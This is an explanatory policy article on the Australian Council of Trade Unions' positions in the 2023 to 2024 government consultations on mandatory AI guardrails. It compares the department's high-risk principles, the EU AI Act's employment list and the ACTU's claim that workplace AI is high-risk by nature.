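# The Australian Council of Trade Unions and the consultations on mandatory guardrails for AI, 2023 to 2024

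## What did the government propose in 2023 and 2024?

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) is the national body that represents Australia's unions to governments and tribunals, mostly on pay and conditions. It also responds to public consultations when a proposed law could change how employers treat workers. Artificial intelligence became relevant to this work once employers could buy software that ranks job applicants, draws up rosters or scores an employee's output. Others shared the unions' concern. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, many of those who gave their views to a Senate committee accepted that AI had benefits but worried seriously about workers' rights and conditions.

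The ACTU took part in two consultations that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran on how to regulate AI. In mid-2023 the department sought comment on a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which asked whether the country needed new rules. In September 2024 it sought comment on a proposals paper with the same main title, which proposed ten legal duties, the "mandatory guardrails", for organisations that build or use high-risk AI. The definition of high-risk would therefore determine which AI the duties covered. The ACTU considered AI that affects work to be high-risk by nature. The department's definition changed considerably between the two papers.

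### The discussion paper of June 2023

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its discussion paper on 1 June 2023. Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, presented it in his announcement, *Safe and responsible AI*, as the start of a discussion about safeguards. The department (2023) invited views on voluntary measures such as tools and principles, enforceable measures such as laws and mandatory standards, or both.

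*Mind the Gap* (2023), by the law firm Cornwalls, reproduced all twenty consultation questions. The department asked what risks existing law failed to cover, where transparency mattered most, and whether the government should ban some applications outright. Several questions dealt with a "risk-based approach", meaning regulation that imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that could cause more harm. The department asked whether this approach should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether it should apply to developers (the organisations that build AI systems), deployers (those that put them to use, such as employers), or both. None of the twenty questions was about work, so a union that wanted to discuss hiring software had to raise it under a general question about gaps or risk.

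Work did come up in the draft risk scheme that the department attached for comment. Two other law firms summarised it: Mellis and Thomas (2023), in *An AI balancing act*, for MinterEllison, and King & Wood Mallesons, in *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*. Put together, their accounts give this picture:

| Draft level | Impacts | Duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
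| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training | Spam filters, computer chess |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Fuller self-assessment, plain-language notices, extra risk management | Judging loan applicants, hiring and evaluating employees |
| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment that outside experts review, published explanations, extra risk management | Surgical robots, self-driving cars |

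AI for hiring and evaluating employees was in the medium-risk category. King & Wood Mallesons left hiring out of its list of examples but included, at medium risk, generative AI that assesses teachers' performance, a form of employee evaluation. The practical difference between medium and high risk was external review. Employers would have assessed their own medium-risk recruitment tools, while external experts would have reviewed the assessments of high-risk tools. According to the National Law Review's *Australian Government Contemplates Asimov's Omnibus* (2023), the department had in mind frequent internal monitoring and training for relevant staff when AI was used for hiring and employee evaluation.

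The definitions alone don't make clear which risk level hiring belongs in. For one rejected applicant, the harm is probably "ongoing and difficult to reverse", which is the medium test. If hundreds of employers buy the same flawed product, the harm could fairly be called "systemic", a term from the top level's definition. But the examples at the top level were machines that could physically injure someone, so a reader of the draft could reasonably have concluded that harm to a person's livelihood would rarely reach that level.

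### The interim response of January 2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first advertised a closing date of 26 July 2023 for submissions, then extended it to 4 August. It received over 500 submissions and counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

The Australian Government published its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) on 17 January 2024. The response reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough where a system could cause harm, but disagreement about which laws were needed. Industry groups mostly wanted the government to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, perhaps a dedicated AI Act.

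Australian policy turned towards compulsory duties at this point, but the government promised only to consult on "the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings. It had not yet decided whether to have them at all. It also promised that low-risk uses could go on "largely unimpeded". The boundary between low and high risk therefore mattered more than it had in 2023, when uses that were hard to classify could be placed in a middle level.

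The government had not yet defined that boundary. It repeated the 2023 idea of impacts that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", acknowledged that respondents disagreed about what high-risk meant, and undertook to define the term for Australia. It also described the European Union's list of specific high-risk uses, which included recruitment. Australia's draft put hiring a level lower than Europe did. The government otherwise mentioned work only briefly. It used an opaque system that assesses job applications as an example of how people could struggle to question a decision, and it included unstable labour markets among the possible systemic harms.

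While it considered mandatory guardrails, the government asked the National AI Centre to develop a voluntary AI safety standard with industry. It also set up a temporary expert group to advise on the guardrails.

### The proposals paper of September 2024

In the proposals paper, the department dropped the three levels. An AI system would either be high-risk, and subject to all the guardrails, or not. A system could be high-risk because of how it was used, or because of the capability of its underlying model alone.

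For uses, the department proposed six principles. An organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant to that person
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law

The sixth principle is the severity and extent of any such harm. The organisation could consider how many people the system might affect, who they are, how likely the harm is, and how well existing measures reduce it. The organisation itself weighs the principles as a whole, without a score or threshold, so an employer would initially decide whether its own software was high-risk. Because the test includes the effectiveness of safeguards, an employer could also argue that its precautions had stopped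 a system from being high-risk before any guardrail applied.

The department knew this left room for doubt and asked whether respondents would prefer a fixed list of uses, as in the EU's law and a Canadian bill. It worried that a list would also cover harmless uses. The EU deals with this by exempting some systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task.

What the department wrote about employment is worth taking slowly, because the wording shifts from one example to the next. It accepted that AI in recruitment, promotion, transfers, pay and termination can have "substantial impacts on a person's opportunities". It then gave four examples:

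- A service that scans CVs and determines whether someone is suitable for a job *would* be high-risk, since it can keep a person out of work and discriminate against groups.
- An automated rostering system *could* be high-risk, for example if it ignored an employee's caring duties.
- A system that evaluates workers' performance for consequential decisions about their employment, say by monitoring computer activity or a factory floor, *may* be high-risk.
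- A system that pre-fills payroll forms from existing attendance data is unlikely to be.

Only the CV scanner is clearly classified as high-risk, which is still a large change from 2023, when hiring was rated medium-risk. But the department offered the examples to illustrate borderline settings and did not propose classifying employment as a whole as high-risk. For rostering and monitoring, employers would have to apply the principles and consider what kind of impact the system has, whether it discriminates, how widely the organisation uses it, and how severe and likely the harm is.

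The paper also contains a table of high-risk uses in other jurisdictions, where employment does appear as a whole category. The entry covers AI in employment matters including "recruitment, referral, hiring, remuneration, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer or termination". The department was summarising the EU and Canadian approaches, not making a proposal for Australia, and it asked whether the same uses were "equally applicable to Australia". Its list of employment matters follows the Canadian draft almost word for word. The list omits the monitoring of workers and the allocation of tasks, which the EU covers and which appear only in a longer table at the back of the paper.

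General-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many different tasks, had their own category. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that once a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. It was inconsistent about which models the category covered. At the start of the chapter, it limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models. Eleven pages later, it proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, while also asking respondents whether it should, and whether a technical measure such as computing power should identify the risky ones. The difference matters to employers because, under the broader version, the guardrails could apply to an office assistant built on a general-purpose model even if staff used it only to tidy up meeting notes.

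### The ten guardrails

An organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the rules.
2. Run a risk management process that finds risks and reduces them.
3. Secure the system and keep track of the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards.
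5. Make sure that people can understand the system, oversee it and step in.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI produced the content.
7. Give people whom the system harms a way to challenge its use or its results.
8. Share information about data, models and risks with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
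10. Complete a conformity assessment, which certifies that the organisation has met the guardrails.

This list does not name workers, but the department's definition of "end user" covers them because it includes anyone a system affects after deployment. An employee whose roster is set by an algorithm would be an end user even if she never used the software. Her employer, as deployer, would have to tell her about the AI under guardrail 6 and give her a way to complain under guardrail 7. The developer would be mainly responsible for the conformity assessment, which would be done before the system went on the market. The department left open whether the developer, a third party or a public body would carry it out. If developers could certify themselves, the assessment would be weaker than the outside review in the 2023 draft.

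None of the ten proposed mandatory guardrails is a duty to engage stakeholders. The omission stands out because the government released its Voluntary AI Safety Standard in the same week (Robinson and Dawson, *Responsible use of AI*, 2024), and that standard has a separate guardrail for stakeholder engagement. The standard offers practical guidance to any Australian organisation but has no legal force. The department hoped that businesses would use it to prepare for the mandatory guardrails.

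In the text above the mandatory list, the department called open engagement with stakeholders "critical" and said it should begin as early as possible. Under guardrail 2, it suggested that organisations consider including workers when they assess the impact of AI in the workplace. An attachment names unions among the groups due "genuine, ongoing consultation", but that passage is about how the government makes its rules, not how employers introduce software. Nobody could enforce the suggestion about including workers, so unions would have to rely on existing law. The department said the guardrails would not replace obligations under other statutes, and it named the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment law, which includes duties to consult workers about major change.

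### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department set out three legal routes and did not choose between them.

One option was to amend existing laws, with each government agency reviewing its own statutes and adding guardrails where they were missing. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, so the disruption would be small. But agencies could move at different speeds and define terms differently, and some might not act at all. Duties that apply before a product reaches the market would be possible only where a statute already allows for them, as the law on medical devices does.

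Under the **framework law** option, Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in a single statute. The definitions would have no force until other laws were amended to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing penalties. This would make the definitions consistent, but regulators with no power over AI developers would not gain any.

**A new AI Act** would impose the duties directly on both developers and deployers, and an independent regulator would enforce them. The regulator could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Where another law already met or exceeded the standard, that law could take precedence. The department thought this the most consistent of the three options, but said it could cause duplication and that a regulator would need time and money.

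The department was most critical of the first route, which it expected to produce separate regimes for different sectors and leave some harms not covered by any of them. The worked examples in this part of the paper came from medical devices and online safety. The department did not work through what any of the routes would mean for employment law, so a reader could not tell whether a worker with a complaint about an algorithm would go to a workplace tribunal, an AI regulator or both.

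The consultation ran from 4 September to 4 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page gives a total of over 300 submissions, down from 500 or more the year before.

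## What did the ACTU ask for?

The ACTU wanted a say in AI policy well before the department ran either consultation. In *Responsible Innovation* (March 2019), it responded to a white paper that recommended a national organisation to oversee the effects of AI and automation on society. The ACTU agreed that Australia needed such an organisation and that the white paper had identified several significant risks, but called the paper "fundamentally flawed" for ignoring what the technology might do to millions of workers.

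The ACTU made its support conditional on the organisation including the ACTU and other unions, planning transitions for affected workers, and counting the costs of automation as well as the economic opportunity. The ACTU also wanted the organisation to consider levies on those who gained most from higher capital productivity, and cited the restructuring of Australia's wharves as a precedent.

The ACTU's *Policies, Publications & Submissions 2023* (2023), which covers July to December, contains no submission on the 2023 discussion paper, though the ACTU could have made one without listing it there.

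On 21 May 2024 the ACTU was due to give evidence to a Senate committee on the adoption of AI, together with the unions for shop workers, transport workers and university staff. In its media release for the hearing, the ACTU (2024) called for a "worker-centred approach" to adopting and regulating AI. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, said that employers were already subjecting workers to unreasonable surveillance and hiring and firing them by algorithm. He also complained of companies stealing creative work and of discrimination by "bosses' bots". He wanted the government to eliminate these risks, whereas the department later asked organisations only to find and reduce them. He also wanted workers to share in any productivity gains. "There should be no decision about us without us," he said. The release contains little about what law would achieve this.

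### The Congress policy of June 2024

The ACTU set out the detail a few weeks later, when its Congress, the meeting at which member unions set policy, adopted a 78-paragraph statement called *Artificial Intelligence*. The government had by then promised to consult on mandatory guardrails but had not published any, so the statement isn't a response to the ten guardrails and doesn't use the term "high-risk".

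Congress wanted employers to use AI to augment work rather than eliminate it, and saw a use for AI in predicting dangers such as aggression from patients. It expected the effects to be very large. According to the policy, AI will affect between 40 and 60 percent of all jobs in the world, and 7.2 million Australian employees, about half the workforce, will have to learn new skills. The 7.2 million includes 3.3 million people whose jobs AI would augment and 3.9 million who would face "disruption". The policy has no source for the global or the Australian estimate, and neither is a forecast of job losses.

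Congress asked for a National Artificial Intelligence Authority to coordinate the government's efforts. The policy does not mention powers for the authority to investigate employers or fine developers. Congress also did not repeat the 2019 condition that unions have a place on the oversight body. Instead, it asked for a new division of the federal employment department, which would develop rules and training on AI at work by "tripartite means", with government, employers and unions all taking part.

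On enforcement, Congress wanted "legally binding mechanisms" and rejected voluntary codes. A voluntary safety standard alone could not have met this demand. Congress did not ask for a single AI Act, and any of the three legal routes that the department published in September might have been enough.

The ACTU also called the choice between rights-based and risk-based regulation a false one, but then put rights first, "buttressed by" risk. A purely risk-based scheme imposes few or no duties on systems below its risk threshold, whereas rights apply at any level of risk. The ACTU wanted *all* decision-making that affects workers, with or without AI, to be open to review, so a worker could ask why she lost a shift without first having to show that the software was dangerous.

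The policy departs furthest from current practice on **consultation**. The Minerals Council of Australia, a mining industry group that opposes the unions' proposals, writes in *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025) that existing rules require employers to consult affected employees once they have made a "definite decision" to introduce a major workplace change that is likely to have a significant effect on them. By then the employer may well have chosen the product. Employees can still influence how the employer introduces it and perhaps softens its effects, but it is late for them to influence whether the employer buys it.

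In response to AI, the ACTU wanted a new regime in which employers consult workers before making final decisions. According to the Minerals Council, the ACTU had already argued in the Termination, Change and Redundancy Case of 1984 that employers should consult workers before deciding, but the federal industrial tribunal rejected this as impractical.

The policy is less clear about how early workers should be involved and how much influence they should have, because it words the demand in several ways. In one paragraph, employers would have to consult about the "potential use" of AI, which could mean before they have any firm plan. In another, they would have to consult before the decision is final. A third would give workers a right "to not just be consulted but to participate in decision making". Even early consultation leaves the decision with the employer, while participation might not,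 but Congress did not explain whether participation meant a vote, a seat on a committee, or a more serious kind of consultation.

The ACTU wanted workers to have **the right to challenge decisions** through both internal and external review, so that they could go beyond their own employer. It also wanted them to have a right to know who made a decision, how and why. Identifying the decision-maker was meant to stop employers from blaming the software, or trying to "hide behind the veil" of a machine. The organisation would remain responsible for a dismissal or a discriminatory decision even where AI had made or influenced it. Technology providers could share that responsibility through stronger accessorial liability, which is liability for involvement in someone else's breach of the law.

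The ACTU asked for **the right to refuse AI** in a narrow form and a broad one. In the narrow form, workers could reject AI completely, in the public interest, in fields where it would be inappropriate or carry undue risk. The only example given was medical decision-making. The ACTU then called for the removal of any barriers to workers "determining how they will interact and work with technology including AI", a freedom that "may include" medical decisions. Read literally, this broad form could extend to a warehouse worker who doesn't want to wear a scanner. The narrow form resembles the professional judgement that doctors and nurses already exercise, and it is much easier to defend.

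The wording on surveillance is similarly loose. Congress declared that every worker has a right to "work free of surveillance", and twelve paragraphs later committed unions to seeking "reasonable limits" on it. Filming a loading dock for safety would breach the first but could easily comply with the second. Policies that many unions negotiate together often contain inconsistencies like this, and the more modest wording is probably the better guide to what the ACTU would accept.

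The other workplace demands mostly concern existing law. Congress wanted a review of the Fair Work Act so that the Act could deal with disputes about AI and provide a clear power to arbitrate them, meaning to impose a binding outcome. It wanted to remove restrictions on what unions and employers can bargain over, extend privacy protection to employee records, and give contractors the same rights as employees. It also wanted an outright ban on using AI to make decisions about injured workers' claims for accident compensation.

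Much of what else it asked for goes beyond the workplace. Congress wanted permanent labels on all AI-produced content, and it wanted developers to get consent from, and pay, the people whose work they use to train models. It also wanted legal protection for the cultural and intellectual property of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples.

### The October 2024 submission

The ACTU's *Policies, Publications & Submissions 2024* (2024) does not include its submission on the mandatory guardrails. The best evidence of the submission's content is a sentence that an opponent, the Minerals Council, quoted and cited to page 6. In that sentence, the ACTU described AI systems that "impact the world of work" and might affect the work people do, the conditions in which they do it, and how work is allocated, managed and distributed. It concluded that such AI "is by its nature high risk".

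The Minerals Council quoted the sentence twice, with "affecting" in one place and "affect" in the other, so at least one version departs from the original. The Council also listed the claim among the positions in "the ACTU policy", but the claim is not in the Congress policy, and the Council's own footnote cites the October submission. These discrepancies are no reason to think that the Council invented the claim. The difference in wording is trivial, and the longer quotation, which is the one to rely on, includes "by its nature".

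The sentence can be read in two ways. It could cover only systems that affect all three things at once, which would mostly be software for managing people, such as programs for rostering, allocating tasks or tracking output. Or it could cover systems that affect any one of them. The words "in any manner", which the ACTU attached to the list, favour the second reading, and it is hard to think of workplace software which that reading would exclude. Even the program that pre-fills payroll forms, the department's example of a system unlikely to be high-risk, changes the payroll clerk's work.

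On either reading, the claim would mean that employers no longer decide whether their systems are high-risk. If AI in rostering is high-risk by nature, an employer has no principles to weigh and couldn't avoid the guardrails by pointing to its own precautions. This also narrows the gap between the two approaches that Congress had discussed in June. If every workplace system automatically crosses the threshold, the threshold has no practical effect at work, and the duties would apply there much as rights do. The ACTU may not have had this in mind when it wrote the sentence.

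One sentence isn't enough to establish which legal route the ACTU preferred in October, which uses of AI it singled out, or what it wanted to change in the ten guardrails. Its later statements are clearer about the legal route. In a November 2024 release, *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse*, the ACTU called an overarching AI Act vital. The following month, in *One in three workers at risk from AI* (2024), it promised to use consultations with the department to argue for coordinated action across the whole economy. By July 2025, in *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI*, it was asking for both an AI Act and a National AI Authority. The ACTU plausibly favoured an Act already in October, but it could also have settled on one afterwards.

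The online library Policy Commons lists a 16-page *Submission to the Department of Industry Science and Resources* (2024) that may be the missing ACTU text. Its table of contents gives the date as October 2024 and includes headings on CV scanning, rostering, surveillance, wage setting and transfers. However, the entry names no author, and other union bodies also responded. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, which represents unions in the state of Victoria, published *Victorian Unions' Response to the Proposed Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, which identified where the guardrails needed to improve to protect workers. The media and arts union MEAA (2024) made a submission warning of job losses and worse conditions in the creative industries.

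### Guardrails or employment law?

Even if the government had adopted the ten guardrails as drafted and accepted that every use of AI at work was high-risk, workers would have gained only some of what the ACTU Congress wanted in June 2024. All the demands in this table come from the Congress policy.

| Demand | What the guardrails could provide | What would need other law |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of decisions | Notice that AI made or informed the decision, and a system that people can understand | A right to the reasons in one's own case |
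| Internal and external review | A way to challenge the system's use or results | A tribunal with power to overturn an employment decision |
| Less bias and discrimination | Risk management, checks on data, testing and monitoring | Remedies for people who suffer discrimination |
| Humans make final decisions | Human oversight and the ability to step in | A rule that a person must decide |
| Consultation before final decisions | A suggestion to include workers when assessing impact | An earlier duty to consult, probably in the Fair Work Act |
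| A right to refuse AI in some fields | Nothing | Protection for workers who refuse |
| Bargaining and arbitration over AI | Nothing | Changes to the Fair Work Act |

The upper rows are mostly about how well a system works and whether people can find out what it did, which product-style regulation handles well. The lower rows are about who has power in the workplace, and the department did not write the guardrails to redistribute that power.

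The ACTU's complaint about consultation concerned timing, and the department could not have dealt with it by simply copying the stakeholder guardrail from its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). A mandatory version would have needed different wording, because the original, "engage your stakeholders and evaluate their needs and circumstances", doesn't specify when an employer must do this in relation to the decision to buy. An employer could sign the contract, then survey its staff about their needs, and have a fair claim to have complied.

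Guardrails could still make consultation more useful. *Additional challenges*, a chapter of a later House of Representatives committee report, describes an insurer that consulted about its AI roster changes but could not explain them. Earlier consultation wouldn't have helped much if the insurer didn't understand its own software. Guardrail 8, under which developers and deployers share information about a system, could have given the insurer information to pass on to its staff.

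The guardrails would help some people more than better consultation could. A job applicant rejected by a CV scanner isn't an employee, so she isn't part of the employer's consultation with its workforce. Under the guardrails, she would still get notice and a way to complain as an "end user", and so would a contractor whose jobs an algorithm allocates. The guardrails would also impose duties directly on developers if the government chose a legal route that covered them, whereas workplace consultation involves only an employer and its workers.

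Under the proposals paper, a high-risk label would have triggered only the ten guardrails, so the ACTU's October claim would not by itself have secured consultation before a decision. For that, the ACTU would have needed Parliament to change employment law, which Parliament could do without classifying any AI system as high-risk. The Minerals Council took the claim to imply broad duties to consult on any use of AI, whatever its risk or impact, but that doesn't follow from the proposals paper.

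## Should all AI that affects work count as high-risk?

Only one sentence of the ACTU's October 2024 submission is known, and it is a conclusion without a supporting argument. Other organisations have made most of the argument, though usually for a narrower position.

### Why work might be a special case

Employers control workers' incomes, and workers can't choose the software that manages them. A shop assistant who thinks the rostering program treats her unfairly can put up with it or look for another job. In its proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources made the more general point that legal and similarly significant effects matter particularly where people cannot reasonably opt out of a system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act, justify covering recruitment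 software on the grounds that recruiters have far more power and information than candidates, and that their decisions can shape a person's career and livelihood.

Managers had this power long before AI. The Victorian Trades Hall Council's *Supplementary evidence* (2024) to a state parliamentary inquiry says that software can now do the managing, and that a growing number of people who drive, deliver, pack or answer calls take their instructions from an app. If that software is biased, it can affect the staff of every employer that buys it, rather than the one team a biased supervisor would affect.

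Workers may also be unable to tell that anything has gone wrong. The department's paper mentions an Amazon hiring program, since abandoned, that favoured men over women. A woman it turned down would have seen only her own rejection, which is no evidence of a pattern. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) warns that someone who brings a claim under the Fair Work Act or federal discrimination law could face an "unattainable burden of proof" if nobody can explain how the AI reached its result.

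Besides a high-risk label, another possible response is to reverse the burden of proof, as ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, suggests. The employer would then have to show that it had acted lawfully. This would help people after they had been harmed, and ADM+S also wants more effort to prevent harm.

Organisations would also have to classify their own AI. In its submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney expected even conscientious organisations to make mistakes, because the judgement involves so many factors. It said an organisation could wrongly escape the guardrails or waste money on guardrails that didn't apply. Employers have a financial reason to prefer the first mistake. If all AI at work counted as high-risk, they wouldn't have to make this judgement.

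These are good arguments about AI that makes or shapes decisions about workers, but they have little to do with a spellchecker. A further argument, about health and safety, extends beyond individual decisions. The ACTU Congress treated work intensification, reduced autonomy and lower job control as health and safety risks, and a system that sets the pace in a warehouse can cause all of them without assessing anyone. The Australia Institute's *Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024) also includes work intensification among the risks of AI at work, separately from discrimination and bias.

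Job losses are harder to address by classifying AI as high-risk. The Ai Group's *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* includes a 2024 survey by the group, a national employers' organisation, in which 23 percent of businesses expected AI to reduce their headcount, 15 percent expected an increase and 62 percent expected no net effect. The guardrails deal with systems that go wrong, but a program could be accurate, well documented and open to challenge and still put a payroll clerk out of work. Classifying that program as high-risk would do very little to help the clerk.

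### What Europe does

The department's principles would have employers weigh possible harms and their own safeguards, while the ACTU's rule would leave them almost no judgement to make. The EU's AI Act is somewhere between the two. It has a closed list of high-risk uses, and its employment entry covers systems for recruitment and selection, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The entry also covers systems used to make decisions on workers' terms, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits, and to monitor or evaluate performance.

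A provider, usually the vendor, can exempt a listed system that does one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
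- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning it processes personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work.

The European Commission's draft examples show how fine the distinctions can be. A program that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a human recruiter is exempt. If the program works out the necessary qualifications itself, or also scores CVs against the description, it is high-risk.

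Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category in Europe. A system can qualify if its output materially influences a decision, even where a manager formally makes it, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk label in Europe, whereas in Australia the department would have let an employer count its safeguards, presumably including human review, as a reason why the label didn't apply. Europe's approach is better here because a manager who approves 300 automated rejections in an afternoon provides little real protection.

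The EU has moved the judgement from the employer to the vendor and reduced it to a few questions, but the vendor still judges its own claim to an exemption. The law firm Osborne Clarke says in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions may be narrower than many vendors expect.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new date. Australia can therefore use the European rules as a model for drafting, but there will be no evidence of whether they work for another year.

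### One example under all three rules

Suppose a retailer buys a CV scanner that rejects applicants, a program that draws up the weekly roster, and a tool that transcribes meetings. The results for this example are an interpretation of the rules, not rulings by a regulator.

| Tool | Department's principles | EU list | ACTU's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV scanner | High-risk | High-risk, no exemption | High-risk on the broad reading |
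| Automated roster | Depends on the likely harm and the safeguards | High-risk if it uses workers' behaviour or traits, otherwise arguable | High-risk |
| Meeting transcription | Probably not high-risk as a use | Not high-risk if it only transcribes | High-risk on the broad reading |

All three rules can cover the CV scanner, although the ACTU's wording causes a small problem. If a system has to affect the work, its conditions and its allocation all at once, a CV scanner might not qualify, because it affects who gets the job but not the job itself. The ACTU is very unlikely to have meant to leave out the clearest case, which is another reason to read its sentence broadly.

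The choice of rule matters most for the roster. One version of the program might fill shifts using expected sales and the hours that staff say they can work. Another might predict who is likely to call in sick and give that person fewer shifts. The EU list plainly covers the program that predicts sick leave, and its vendor can't claim an exemption because the program profiles workers. The vendor of the simpler program could argue that it uses no personal traits, but the list also covers decisions that affect the terms of employment, and a roster that cuts someone's hours may well do that. Under the department's principles, the retailer would have to consider discrimination, caring duties and the likelihood of harm. The ACTU's rule covers both programs without that assessment.

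That simplicity is useful because staff can't easily tell the two programs apart. The shop workers' union, the SDA, complains of "black-box rostering" in *AI For All of Us* (2026), and an employee who sees only her shifts doesn't know what produced them. The simpler program could also hurt her if it can't record that she collects a child from school at three.

The ACTU's rule looks much less attractive when applied to transcription. On the broad reading, a transcription tool is high-risk from the first day because it changes the work of whoever used to take the minutes. The retailer and the vendor would need a risk management process, records and a conformity assessment for meeting notes. In Europe, a tool that only transcribes isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Even in a job interview, turning speech into text looks much like converting unstructured data into structured data, which is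 one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. The result changes if the vendor adds a score for each applicant's answers. The European Commission would also treat a separate transcriber and scorer as one system if their combined output influenced the hiring decision.

The best defence of the ACTU's rule is that employers can easily find new uses for a harmless tool. A manager could search a year of transcripts to see who rarely speaks. The European assessment takes place before sale and is based on the vendor's stated purpose, so it wouldn't cover this new use. Someone at the retailer would have to notice that the purpose had changed. But the law could apply the guardrails when the new use begins, without applying them to everyone who only uses the tool to take minutes.

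A blanket rule makes most sense where harmful and harmless systems are hard to tell apart. That is true of rostering systems, but a transcription tool is easy to distinguish from a CV scanner.

### Risky compared with what?

In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent economic adviser, objected to measuring AI against a world without risk. It would compare a self-driving car, for example, with a competent licensed driver, not with roads on which nobody dies. It argued that regulators should then weigh the harm a rule would prevent against its cost, including lost innovation. The Commission didn't discuss employment, but its argument conflicts with calling a whole field high-risk "by its nature".

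In hiring, the comparison is with human recruiters, who are also biased. If a scanner discriminates less than they do, it could make hiring fairer, and rules that discouraged employers from using it would do harm. The ACTU's sentence does not address this possibility.

But comparing the scanner with the recruiters requires testing the scanner and finding out how well the recruiters did before, and rejected applicants can't do either. Testing is one of the guardrails, so an employer arguing that its scanner beats its recruiters would need much of the information that the high-risk label would require it or the vendor to collect.

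The Productivity Commission also thought that competition and reputation might control some risks well enough, and that existing law might be enough where harm can be reversed and compensated. Competition is a weak protection for workers because the vendor's customer is the employer. Rostering software that saves on wages by making hours unpredictable might sell very well. A worker can be compensated for a lost shift, but only if she can find out why she lost it.

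Its doubts about lists are more persuasive, because an incomplete or outdated list gives false certainty. It therefore preferred to start from principles and add examples of high-risk and low-risk uses as guidance, if regulators could keep them current. The ACTU's rule would at least not go out of date as a list can, since it covers any new use of AI at work.

### The burden on firms

Ai Group was worried mainly about small and medium-sized businesses, which might have to spend money meant for research or expansion on compliance staff or consultants. It asked for grants, templates, simpler procedures and a phased start. It didn't reject the guardrails, and accepted that following them could bring small firms more trust and better risk management.

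It also criticised any scheme that treats risk as all or nothing, and recommended something like Australia's fire danger ratings, which have several levels. The criticism was aimed at the department's design, but it applies more strongly to the ACTU's rule, which would put the transcription tool and the CV scanner under the same label. The department did say that guardrails should fit each system's risk profile. If the duties for a low-impact tool were only a page of records, a wide definition would add little burden, but those duties would also protect workers very little, and the label might serve no clear purpose.

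On employment, Ai Group argued that workplace law was already exceptionally prescriptive, with interdependent rules on discrimination, safety, surveillance and other matters. It said workplace relations needed its own approach to avoid unintended consequences. But the number of laws doesn't show that any of them lets a worker find out how an algorithm works. The ACTU Congress also wanted changes to employment law specifically, so the two organisations disagreed less about where to regulate than about how much regulation was needed.

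They disagreed more about complaints. Ai Group supported a way to challenge AI-enabled decisions "where there is no human oversight". An employer could avoid such a challenge by having a manager click "approve".

### Would the label give unions a veto?

The Minerals Council of Australia argued that the ACTU's rule disregards actual risk and is part of a programme that would give unions an effective veto over new technology. The complaint about risk is fair if the ACTU meant its words broadly, as the transcription tool shows. Whether the programme would give unions such a veto depends on how consultation works now.

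The duty to consult begins only when an employer has made a "definite decision" on major change, so the hypothetical retailer could spend months comparing rostering products and negotiating a price before it had to consult anyone. It might never have to consult about the transcription tool, because the change might not be major or its effect might not be significant.

The rule dates from the 1984 test case in which the ACTU failed to win earlier consultation. The Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, a predecessor of the Fair Work Commission, used the case to develop a standard consultation clause for industrial awards, which are binding instruments that set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation. The Minerals Council says that the duty in the Fair Work Act follows that standard and that unions have been trying to reopen the question ever since.

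The Minerals Council considers the 1984 outcome balanced, and that view has some merit. Before a decision, there may be no firm plan to discuss, and many ideas are dropped. With software, however, much is fixed at purchase, including what data the product uses and what it is designed to optimise. A House of Representatives committee later found that outcomes were generally positive where employers consulted workers about AI, and that consultation could prevent wasted capital spending.

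A table in the Minerals Council's paper shows fairly clearly where the veto charge comes from. It matches union powers with ACTU demands, and under veto powers it lists the right to challenge decisions and the right to reject AI in the public interest. The table doesn't include the high-risk claim.

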